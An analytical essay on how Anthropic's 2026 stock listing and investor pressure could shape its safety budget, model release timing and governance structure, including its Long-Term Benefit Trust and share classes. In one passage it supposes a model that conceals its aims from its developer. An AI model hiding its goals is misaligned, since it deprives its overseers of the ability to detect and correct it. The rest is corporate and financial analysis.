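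That willingness to spend on data centres may not extend to safety, partly because of accounting rules. Meta spreads the cost of a server over five and a half years but counts research costs immediately, so cutting a dollar from research adds more than five times as much to this year's profit as cutting a dollar from servers. Most of a developer's work on misalignment probably counts as research, which the companies Terry studied trimmed while leaving capital expenditure alone.

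However, the largest companies have little to gain from such a cut. Alphabet has roughly 12 billion shares, so it needs about $150 million before tax to add one cent to its earnings per share. In the third quarter it lost $8.7 billion on its holdings in other companies, or more than 50 cents a share. No plausible change to a safety budget would reliably raise results like those above a forecast. Even if analysts exclude such losses, the quarterly surprises in advertising and cloud sales are large. Executives who want to save money also have larger budgets they could cut.

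Anthropic is more exposed to this pressure because it is close to breaking even. Its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million was about 12% of its average quarterly spending on research computing and infrastructure earlier in the year. A developer could turn such a loss into a profit by running fewer experiments, and it would probably protect the ones that lead to products. In its last quarter before listing, Anthropic accepted charges for matching donations that turned a profit into a loss. It may have had little control over their timing, but a company determined to show investors a profit would have tried hard to avoid them. Its first results as a listed company will be a better test because it will then have a consensus forecast to meet.

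The protections that Caskey and Ozel identified are weak for AI. A worker's injury quickly raises a company's insurance premiums, and a union or a government customer may notice it. A model that conceals its aims costs its developer nothing until something goes wrong, and Anthropic warns that insurers might be unable to cover the worst case. Government contracts rewarded safe workplaces, but the US government stopped buying from Anthropic because the company insisted on restrictions.

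Researchers would also struggle to detect cuts to safety at AI developers. Caskey and Ozel needed 35,000 records to find a 12% difference in workplace injuries, which happen to about one worker in 25 each year. Fewer than ten companies build the most capable models and report to shareholders, and a catastrophe may happen once or never. Departures of safety staff are probably the nearest equivalent to a count of injuries. Bernstein found that inventors leave more often after an IPO, so some departures from Anthropic over the next year would be normal and would not by themselves show that it had lowered its standards.

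Nearly all of these studies assume that executives are trying to meet a profit target. Investors value a young AI developer mainly for its growth, so its executives may care more about revenue. Cutting the safety budget does not raise a quarter's revenue, but releasing a model a few weeks earlier can.

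## Do investor expectations affect when AI models are released?

Releasing a model a few weeks early can raise a quarter's revenue because customers move quickly to the newest version. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that model versions released in the six months to 30 September 2026 brought in over 80% of its third-quarter revenue.

Anthropic also tells investors that delaying or limiting releases could slow it down relative to less cautious rivals. Before its IPO, it had already delayed pre-training a new base model while it strengthened its defences against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Pre-training is the first and usually most expensive stage of training.

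Customers can also move to a rival's newest model, as they did after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Just over two weeks later, Reuters reported in *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Astra accounted for about 13% of the business AI spending tracked by Ramp, a corporate expense platform, against about 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable. Developers using OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in over two and a half years. Some investors told Reuters they were reconsidering Anthropic's position as the leading supplier to businesses. Three people said Anthropic was considering releasing a new model before its IPO to counter OpenAI's momentum.

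This is the closest thing to direct evidence that investors' expectations influence a release date. But it comes from anonymous sources, and losing customers to OpenAI would have been reason enough to release a model even without the prospect of an IPO. The sources also said that Anthropic was still evaluating the model's safety and weighing the cost of new releases against profitability, because rising interest rates had made investors care more about how soon companies would make a profit. Investors can therefore press a company to release fewer models as well as more.

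### What a 90-day delay would cost

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that before a board approves a launch, it should ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay, including which computing bills would continue and how the company's forecasts would change. Outsiders can build a rough version of this model for Anthropic with six assumptions.

1. The new model would otherwise go on sale on the first day of a quarter, and the delay lasts the whole quarter.
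2. Without a new model, revenue stays at $16.8 billion, Bloomberg's figure for the third quarter. (Anthropic's later figure of $17.0 billion would raise the results by about 1%.)
3. Recent models bring in 80% of that revenue, or $13.4 billion. The other $3.4 billion doesn't change.
4. The new model would add $1.7 billion in its first quarter. This is a guess, equal to a third of the $5.2 billion by which revenue grew in the third quarter.
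5. Anthropic owes SpaceX about $9.3 billion for three months of computing at full capacity, and can neither cancel it nor rent it to someone else.
6. Prices and all other costs stay the same.

In the low case, every customer stays on the older model until the new one arrives. In the high case, everyone who buys the recent models leaves on the first day and stays away all quarter.

| | Model released on time | Low case: customers stay | High case: customers leave |
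|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $18.5 billion | $16.8 billion | $3.4 billion |
| Revenue lost to the delay | None | $1.7 billion | $15.1 billion |
| SpaceX bill | $9.3 billion | $9.3 billion | $9.3 billion |
| Left for all other costs | $9.2 billion | $7.5 billion | −$5.9 billion |

The SpaceX bill is the same in every column, so the delay doesn't add to it. But Anthropic can't reduce the bill when sales fall, and in the high case the quarter's revenue wouldn't cover even this bill.

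The high case is extreme. Some investors told Reuters that Astra was no great threat to Anthropic because large companies take a long time to replace a supplier. If customers left at a steady rate over the quarter, Anthropic would lose about $8.4 billion and have $0.8 billion left after paying SpaceX. The real loss could also last longer than the delay, because some customers would not come back.

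Anthropic could afford any of these outcomes. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion in hand before the IPO, and Anthropic (2026) announced that the underwriters had bought all 147 million extra shares on offer, bringing the total sold to $93.5 billion. The high-case loss would be about 7% of the combined sum. The quarterly result is much more vulnerable to a delay. Bloomberg put Anthropic's adjusted operating margin for the third quarter at 11%, or about $1.8 billion in profit, excluding some costs that appear in the official accounts. Even the low-case loss of $1.7 billion would wipe out nearly all of that profit, so a delay that didn't endanger the company could still determine whether it showed investors a profit.

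On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models, which offers a loose check on these cases. The models were still unavailable when *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* appeared later that month. Anthropic's revenue nevertheless grew by 45% in the following quarter, which looks more like the low case than the high one, although the result also depends on how soon the models came back.

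### Launch dates in other industries

The best research on launch timing is on companies that make packaged goods such as food and toiletries, which launch enough products for researchers to look for patterns. In *Firm Innovation and the Ratchet Effect Among Consumer Packaged Goods Firms*, Moorman, Wies and colleagues (2012) found that listed companies, unlike private ones, timed their launches so that the number rose from one period to the next. This pattern, which the researchers called a ratchet, is what one would expect from managers who want to show investors steady improvement.

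In *Going Public*, Wies and Moorman (2015) used data on about 40,000 product introductions to follow companies through their stock market listings. After listing, companies launched more products and more varieties of each, but they launched fewer breakthroughs and entered fewer categories that were new to them. This fits Bernstein's finding that the quality of companies' patents falls after an IPO.

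If AI developers behave the same way, a listing should lead to more frequent, smaller updates. Smaller updates might help safety by giving testers less to check, but more frequent launches also leave them less time between each one. The comparison has limits, because a month's delay reduces the value of an AI model much more than that of a new yoghurt flavour, so AI developers have less freedom to hold a finished product back for a better date.

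Investors in other industries have usually disliked delays. Hendricks and Singhal (1997), in *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm*, studied 101 companies that announced a late product and found that the announcement cut their market value by 5.25% on average. Most companies delay a product because something has gone wrong, so part of that fall probably reflects the underlying problem.

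### Google, Meta and Anthropic

Google announced Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology. On 8 February, Reuters pointed out that Google's promotional material showed Bard making a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope. Alphabet's shares fell almost 8% that day, a loss of about $100 billion. Alphabet had reported its quarterly results four days before the announcement, which suggests that competition with Microsoft influenced the date more than the earnings calendar did.

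Investors had reason to sell because the mistake suggested that Google had hurried and the whole episode suggested that it was behind Microsoft. The first concern would lead a company to check its next model more carefully, but the second would lead it to move faster. Google opened Bard to the public about six weeks after announcing it, so the fall in its share price didn't hold it back for long.

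Meta has postponed models despite heavy pressure from investors to justify its spending. It previewed Behemoth, the largest of its Llama 4 models, in April 2025. In May, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had delayed its release until autumn or later because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough, and Meta's shares fell more than 2% on the day of the report. In March 2026, the *New York Times* reported that Meta had delayed another model, code-named Avocado, after it trailed competitors' models in internal tests.

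Both of Meta's delays concerned quality. Investors and careful engineers would both want to delay a weak model, because a poor launch embarrasses the company immediately. They are more likely to disagree about a model that scores well but might have a hidden flaw, since holding it back looks to investors like giving up revenue for no reason.

Anthropic faced a choice of that kind in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but decided not to put it on general sale because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to selected companies and organisations so that they could repair important software first. Anthropic was less than two months from its confidential IPO filing, when a company would normally want as much revenue as possible. It is hard to measure how much revenue Anthropic gave up, because it was short of computing power and might not have been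 able to serve everyone who wanted the model, and withholding a product as too powerful to sell is also very effective advertising.

By November Anthropic had a way to sell its best model while still restricting it. It explained in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, and anyone can buy it. Organisations that do cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

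Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, nine days before Anthropic priced its shares above the expected range, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Reuters had reported in September that the company was considering such a release, so Anthropic may have timed Fable 5.2 for investors.

The release date alone can't establish that Anthropic timed the launch for investors. Developers release models so often that coincidences are common. If a company released a notable model every 45 days, one in five random dates would fall within nine days after a release. Astra's success also gave Anthropic a commercial reason to release a model that autumn, whether or not it was selling shares. Reuters reported that Anthropic had already pushed back its IPO and might wait until after the midterm elections, so the company could have scheduled the share sale around a nearly finished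 model. Even if Anthropic did choose the launch date for investors, that would not show that it had cut short any safety tests.

### Comparing release dates with earnings dates

A better test would compare the dates of many releases with the dates investors care about. The end of a quarter matters because later sales don't count towards it. The earnings report comes a few weeks later, and a model released in between can't change the reported revenue but can still improve the company's forecast and the mood on the call.

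The table applies both dates to the first announcement of each main generation of Google's Gemini models up to Gemini 3.

| Model | Announced | Days to end of quarter | Days to next earnings report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 | 6 December 2023 | 25 | 55 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 15 February 2024 | 45 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 11 December 2024 | 20 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 25 March 2025 | 6 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 | 18 November 2025 | 43 | 78 |

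Google's five announcements came an average of 58 days before its next earnings report. The average would be about 45 days if Google ignored the earnings calendar, so it does not seem to have been hurrying models out before its results. All five announcements fell in the second half of a quarter, which would happen by chance about once in 32 times. Staff working towards quarterly goals would produce that pattern, much as drug regulators hurry approvals through in December. But a launch late in the quarter adds little to that quarter's revenue, and sorting five dates in enough ways will eventually produce a pattern by chance.

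A full test would need more releases and rules fixed in advance:

1. Define a major release before looking at any dates, for example as a model that sets a new high for its developer on an independent index of benchmarks.
2. Count how many of a listed developer's major releases fall in the 30 days before an earnings report. If the calendar has no influence, about a third should. Out of 12 releases that would be four, and eight or more would happen by chance only about 2% of the time.
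3. Repeat the count for private developers, using the listed companies' earnings dates. If OpenAI's releases cluster around the same dates, the cause is probably something that affects everyone, such as conferences, holidays or each other's launches.
4. Compare how long each model spent in safety testing. A developer that tests for less time when results are due is taking a risk to please investors, whereas one that only moves an announcement is not.

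Anthropic released models for years before it had any earnings dates, so comparing the timing of its releases before and after that change will eventually be useful. It will take a few years to accumulate enough later releases for the comparison.

### Share prices around releases and delays

Researchers measure how investors react to news with an *event study*. They estimate how a share normally moves with the market, use that to predict its return on the day of the news, and subtract the prediction from the actual return. If a share usually moves 1.5 times as much as the market, and the market falls 2%, the share should fall about 3%. If it falls only 1%, its abnormal return is about plus two percentage points, which the researchers attribute to the news.

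Event studies of model releases have mostly looked at assets other than the developer's own shares. In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) sorted US companies by how much of their staff's work generative AI could affect. After the release of ChatGPT, the shares of the more exposed companies returned 0.4 percentage points a day more than those of the less exposed. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) examined bond yields around major releases in 2023 and 2024 and found that long-term yields tended to fall and stay lower for weeks. Asset prices evidently respond to new models, but neither study tests whether developers choose release dates with investors in mind.

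Part of the difficulty is that OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares in those years, and the value of Alphabet or Microsoft depends on much more than one model. Anthropic's listing removes that obstacle. The first test came soon after, on 30 November, when Dario Amodei announced that the company would delay pre-training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic will use the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that no particular incident prompted the decision.

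Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause will last until the company improves the classifiers that screen for misuse, and some launches have already been delayed. If the next generation reaches customers six weeks late, the lost revenue would be between $0.8 billion and $7 billion under the assumptions used earlier.

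*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. At the IPO valuation of $1.5 trillion, that rise would be worth more than $100 billion. This makes it hard to argue that investors punished the delay, but it doesn't show that they rewarded it.

*AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (The Record, 2026) reports that rumours had spread over the weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption, and that on the Monday the company published research including a new attack on some kinds of encryption. Investors who took this as a sign of powerful models had a reason to buy unrelated to caution. Some may also have taken the delay as a sign of a powerful model, since a company has little need to guard a mediocre one. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more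 than a month in its prospectus. If that was the first part of the same delay, buyers in the IPO had taken it into account.

The shares had traded for only six days, too few to estimate how they normally move. On the first day they opened 34% above the IPO price, according to EconoTimes, and closed 17% above it, a fall of about 13% within hours. US share indexes hit seven-month lows that day, Stan reported. Even the $15.1 billion lost in the high case is only about 1% of the company's value, so it would be hard to distinguish from price swings as large as the first day's.

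### Investors also pay for accidents

Even shareholders who care only about money have reasons to want a careful launch. An AI failure can lead to lawsuits, new laws and lost customers, and Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* adds higher security costs and slower deployment to that list. A software failure in July 2024 shows how large the damage can be. The security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers. Its shares fell 11% that day and were down by more than a third two weeks later, though they recovered within a year.

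That first-day fall gives a rough idea of when a delay would pay for itself. For a $1.5 trillion company, an 11% fall would cost shareholders $165 billion. A delay that cost $1.7 billion, as in the low case, would be worthwhile if it reduced the probability of such a fall by just over one percentage point. In the high case, the reduction would have to be about nine points. Investors should therefore often prefer the delay when customers are likely to wait.

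Executives may not act on this because the cost of a delay will show in the next financial results, while nobody can say how much another month of testing reduces the chance of an accident. The calculation also counts only shareholders' losses. The risk of harming many people who own no Anthropic shares could justify a much longer delay than investors would choose, as Mark Roe's argument about polluters suggests.

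### Anthropic's reluctance to slow down alone

Before November, Anthropic repeatedly said that it would slow down only if others did. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and removed a commitment that could have blocked a release. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the company replaced that commitment with published goals that it grades itself against. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and argued that one company's pause would not make the world safer.

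In June, days after its confidential IPO filing, Anthropic suggested that a slowdown might benefit the world if its global peers agreed to it and someone could enforce it (Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026)). In September, Amodei set out three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Anthropic committed only to the first, letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The second was for developers in democratic countries to agree on limits, and the third was for governments to coordinate worldwide. Amodei noted that some agreements between developers would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

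By the delay calculation, an agreement among all developers to slow down could reduce Anthropic's loss from a delay by up to $13.4 billion per quarter. If Anthropic slows down alone, its customers can go elsewhere, and the loss could approach the high case. If every developer slows down together, customers have no newer model to switch to, and the loss stays near the low case. Anthropic would have reason to insist on slowing down together whether it sincerely feared its own models or only wanted to protect its sales, so its position reveals little about its motives.

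Critics suspected a commercial motive behind Amodei's call for everyone to slow down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing for its IPO when he made the call. A leader benefits if everyone stops where they are. Karpf's argument weakened within days, when Reuters reported that OpenAI was gaining on Anthropic, since a company that is losing its lead has less to gain from a freeze.

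Anthropic changed its position on 30 November by announcing measures that it was taking without waiting for anyone else. Besides the delay, it is moving more than 100 people from the teams that build its models to work on safety and security, in addition to dozens it moved earlier. For 14 days after it trains any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving later ones. Nolan reports that Amodei wants the law to make every developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next. Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter as long, though Amodei says it may grow longer.

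In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. According to Constantin, Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay because the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Constantin also notes that Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for Gemini's latest gains only a day earlier.

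Anthropic faces pressure from critics and customers as well as investors. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and several prominent safety researchers have broken with it in recent months. These critics want a longer delay, but customers may choose a newer Gemini or GPT model instead of waiting. Anthropic must decide in January whether to extend the delay, probably within weeks of reporting its first annual results as a listed company.

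## Can company structure protect a safety decision from shareholders?

If Anthropic decides in January to hold its next models back for longer, shareholders who disagree won't be able to vote the decision down. The company's seven co-founders hold a bare majority of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members are supposed to have no financial interest in the company chooses most of the board. This structure helps a cautious chief executive resist investors, but it is much less help to anyone trying to stop a chief executive from releasing a model too early.

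### How Anthropic divides power

Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors must weigh the interests of shareholders, the company's public purpose, and the interests of other people the company materially affects. Delaware law protects directors who do this in an informed and disinterested way, unless no sensible person could have approved the result. A commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* argued that the board could therefore fire the chief executive, openly expecting this to destroy much of the company's value, and still win in court.

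In Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis compares public benefit corporations with Twitter at the time of Elon Musk's takeover. Musk offered far more than Twitter's advisers thought the company was worth, so its directors could hardly refuse, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. A public benefit corporation's directors would have had more room to say no.

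The same freedom lets directors favour profit, and the public has no legal right to sue them for it. In its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Anthropic assessed itself against five goals it had chosen, from solving the technical problems of AI safety to sharing AI's benefits with everyone.

Anthropic therefore pairs this legal status with a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five trustee seats. The trust's power comes from one of five classes of stock, which Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

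| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects most of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
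| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

If most of the founders can't agree on how to use the Class F share, it votes in the same proportions as the public's Class A shares. The share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders remaining in it for 90 days. After that, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover.

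The trust's majority on the board depends on a seat it cannot fill alone. Of the seven directors, the trust elects three, and ordinary shareholders, with the founders in the majority, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which Ortutay says the founders will probably control. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on this committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company". KSL reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee.

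The trust has also been slow to use its powers. On 7 October, loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a blog post on the arrangements before the listing, that one of the trust's board seats had been empty since a director resigned in May. With three directors on each side, the chief executive could break a tie.

Anthropic had four trustees when it filed its prospectus: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Kevin Frazier, who runs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in Stokel-Walker (2026), *As Anthropic Goes Public*. The founders helped choose the first trustees, which could preserve the company's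 mission or make the trustees less independent.

Shareholders may also be able to override the trust. According to a description published in 2023 by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. Because the size of that majority was secret, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* questioned whether the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The terms were still undisclosed four days before the public filing, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article in Bilanz, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). Anthropic then published the trust agreement with its prospectus. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. Founders and employees who own shares gain when the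 price rises, while the trustees are supposed to have little financial stake.

### A disputed release, step by step

Sharma describes most of the process Anthropic would follow if its safety staff wanted another 90 days to test a model and the finance chief expected the delay to ruin the quarter's financial results.

1. An internal group called the Frontier Red Team tests whether the model could help people carry out cyberattacks. Depending on what the tests find, Anthropic may release the model, delay it, restrict access or withhold it.
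2. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the risk assessment and the release plan are adequate. If they want to wait, the model waits.
3. If they want to go ahead mainly because rivals' models already create most of the danger, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report, the document that sets out the company's reasoning.
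4. The trust can ask outside experts to review the Risk Report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic added these powers in April 2026.
5. If the trust still objects, it can replace the three directors it elects by itself. Four votes make a majority, so it would also need the seventh director or one of the founders' three.

Executives could avoid the third step by justifying the release on other grounds, such as that the safeguards are good enough. Sharma asks who makes sure the company gets the approvals it needs, and how the executives, the board and the trust would settle a disagreement. The prospectus doesn't clearly resolve this either. Frazier told Stokel-Walker he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement for executives to defer to the board on a release.

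Replacing directors takes time, and Anthropic might already be selling the model by then. Gadinis told Ortutay that the trust can't make everyday decisions for directors or managers, and may not be able to remove a majority of the board.

Anthropic can also change the policy itself. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original version committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Since Anthropic rewrote the policy in February, it has listed three more versions, which took effect between 29 April and 8 July. Staff who think the company has broken the policy can report it under separate rules that forbid retaliation.

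Outside shareholders would find it hard to enforce the trust agreement in court. To sue, a shareholder or group must have held at least 10% of the votes attached to "Non-Trust Voting Shares" continuously for a year, and must keep that stake until the case ends. The total excludes shares that trustees own and the founders' Class F share. Anthropic has roughly 17 billion shares. Even if half had no votes, 10% of the rest would cost about $70 billion at the IPO price. Nobody who first bought in the IPO could qualify before November 2027. The trustees, Anthropic and the founders' company can sue without meeting this test, but only the trustees would be likely to do so in a dispute with management.

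Suing over the duty to balance different interests is much easier. Delaware lets shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation bring such a case if they own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. But the law protects directors whether a shareholder objects to a delay or to a release, so courts are unlikely to reverse either decision.

The pause in releases that Eadicicco reported on 30 November tested few of these arrangements, because Dario Amodei announced it himself. The founders' votes would have mattered if investors had tried to force him to release the models, and the trust's powers would have mattered if he had wanted to release them and the trustees had disagreed.

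### Founder control at other developers

Founders control several of Anthropic's rivals too, but those companies have no equivalent of the trust.

| Developer | Who controls the board | Who can stop a release if the chief executive wants it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The founders and the trust share control | The board; the trust directly in one situation |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation | The foundation's safety committee |
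| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61% of the votes | The board he elects |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half the votes | The board they elect |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk, with a majority of the votes | The board he elects |

Zuckerberg owns only about an eighth of Meta's shares, so other shareholders bear most of the cost of his expensive decisions. His control of the company helped him raise AI spending despite a falling share price, and he could just as easily use it to withhold a dangerous model for a year. Musk could have withdrawn Grok's Spicy mode without fearing a shareholder revolt, but SpaceX kept selling it. Founder control makes a company's choices depend more on the founder's views, whether or not the founder is cautious.

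OpenAI comes closer to giving someone else the power to block a release. Stokel-Walker reports that its foundation owns 26% of the business and can appoint and remove every director. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Unless the committee steps in, chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates makes the decision.

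Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." But Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September, attends the business's board meetings without a vote. The committee's formal power over releases is clearer than that of Anthropic's trust, but outsiders can't yet tell whether it would use that power against Altman's wishes.

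### Do unequal votes make companies more patient?

Companies that give founders extra votes often say this lets them plan for the long term. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 41% of US IPOs in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Shares of technology companies with unequal votes beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while shares of those with equal votes trailed by 2.4 points.

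Unequal votes may not have caused the gap. Investors are more likely to accept weak voting rights when a company looks exceptional, so the best companies may have been the ones able to adopt unequal votes.

In *Growth opportunities, short-term market pressure, and dual-class share structure*, Jordan, Kim and Liu (2016) found that companies whose shares carry unequal votes faced less short-term pressure than similar companies with equal votes, and that the pressure rose at companies that later gave every share the same vote. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste found in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* that companies with unequal votes tend to be worth more than similar companies when they go public, but that this advantage fades within about six to nine years. The protection may therefore be most useful while a company is young, but the founders' share at Anthropic has no fixed end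 date.

These studies measure investors, growth and value, not injuries, recalls or anything else that resembles an unsafe AI release. If unequal votes reduce the temptation to cut corners before an earnings report, they should reduce some of the harm that Caskey and Ozel found in workplaces. But a founder who is free to ignore analysts can also ignore a regulator's warning for longer, since shareholders can't vote the founder out.

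### Public benefit corporations after listing

There is little evidence on this question. Ortutay names the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems, all much smaller than Anthropic. Veeva listed in 2013 as an ordinary company and became a public benefit corporation in 2021, so investors don't always resist the change. But none of the three sells a product that could cause a catastrophe, and investors can easily support a public purpose that rarely costs them money. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly.

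Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, came closer to that test, though it was never a public benefit corporation. When it went public in 2015, it held a certificate from the nonprofit B Lab for its social and environmental standards. It would eventually have had to become a public benefit corporation to keep the certificate. In 2017 activist investors bought shares and complained about its costs. The board replaced the chief executive and cut jobs, and Etsy later gave up the certificate instead of converting.

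Activists could threaten Etsy's directors because its founders had no controlling vote. Anthropic's founders can defeat activists in any ordinary shareholder vote. They could also block an attempt to end the company's status as a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware law, ending that status normally needs only a board proposal and a majority of the votes.

### Shareholders who want more caution

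Some shareholders press for more safety. The investment firm Arjuna Capital put nearly the same proposal to Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, asking each company to report regularly on the risks of misinformation produced with its AI. All three boards opposed it.

Founders' votes make such proposals look less popular than they are. If a founder with 61% of the votes opposes a proposal that gets 17% overall, at least 17 ÷ 39, or about 44%, of the other votes supported it. The share is higher if some of those shareholders didn't vote.

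| Meeting | Votes in favour | Votes the founders held | Support among other shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | 21% | Negligible | 21% |
| Meta, May 2024 | 17% | About 61% | At least 43% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | 18% | About 51% | At least 36% |

Meta's proposal got the lowest total support but the most support from outside investors, and it would have failed even if all of them had backed it. Such proposals are advisory, so a majority wouldn't have bound the company. Directors who ignore a majority vote often face opposition when they stand for re-election, but Zuckerberg has enough votes to re-elect Meta's directors despite that opposition.

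The request was also modest, since a report on misinformation wouldn't delay a model's release. Shareholders pressing for safety have mostly asked developers to disclose more, and few have asked them to forgo revenue.

Anthropic's founders also hold a majority of the votes on shareholder proposals, according to KSL, so a proposal they oppose can get at most 49.9%. Under the SEC's current rules, a shareholder must also have held at least $25,000 of stock for a year before submitting a proposal, or a smaller stake for longer. Someone who first bought in the IPO will therefore have to wait until late 2027, unless the SEC rescinds the rule first.

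### The dispute over Anthropic's listing

Some former allies think Anthropic's structure protects the wrong people. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, says many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to "get everyone killed". Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September over safety concerns, spoke at the protest held on the day the company listed, which called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. If these critics are right that the founders are moving too fast, giving the founders control over shareholder votes increases the danger.

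Anthropic replied that it wants to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that developers compete on safety. Its defenders can also point out that the listing required Anthropic to file the trust agreement, so outsiders can now read it. Gadinis told Ortutay that the incentive to be open with investors could be as powerful as any of the company's special arrangements. The IPO also raised money that would help pay for a long delay.

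Even when investors can't win a vote, they still have influence because the share price affects how easily the company can raise money and keep employees. Nolan reports that Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and had fallen closer to $1 trillion by 28 November. To raise $50 billion, Anthropic would have to sell about 2.8% of itself at the first valuation and 5% at $1 trillion. At $1 trillion, an employee's shares that were worth $1 million on the first day would be worth about $570,000, and a rival could more easily hire that person away. Anthropic needs its most skilled employees for safety work as well as for building models.

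Lenders and partners can apply pressure without any votes. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on Anthropic's revenue. If delaying a model release made Anthropic miss Google's targets, it could lose funding as well as sales. Interest on the Broadcom notes is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion, it would owe about $3.8 billion more after a year, whether or not it had released a model.

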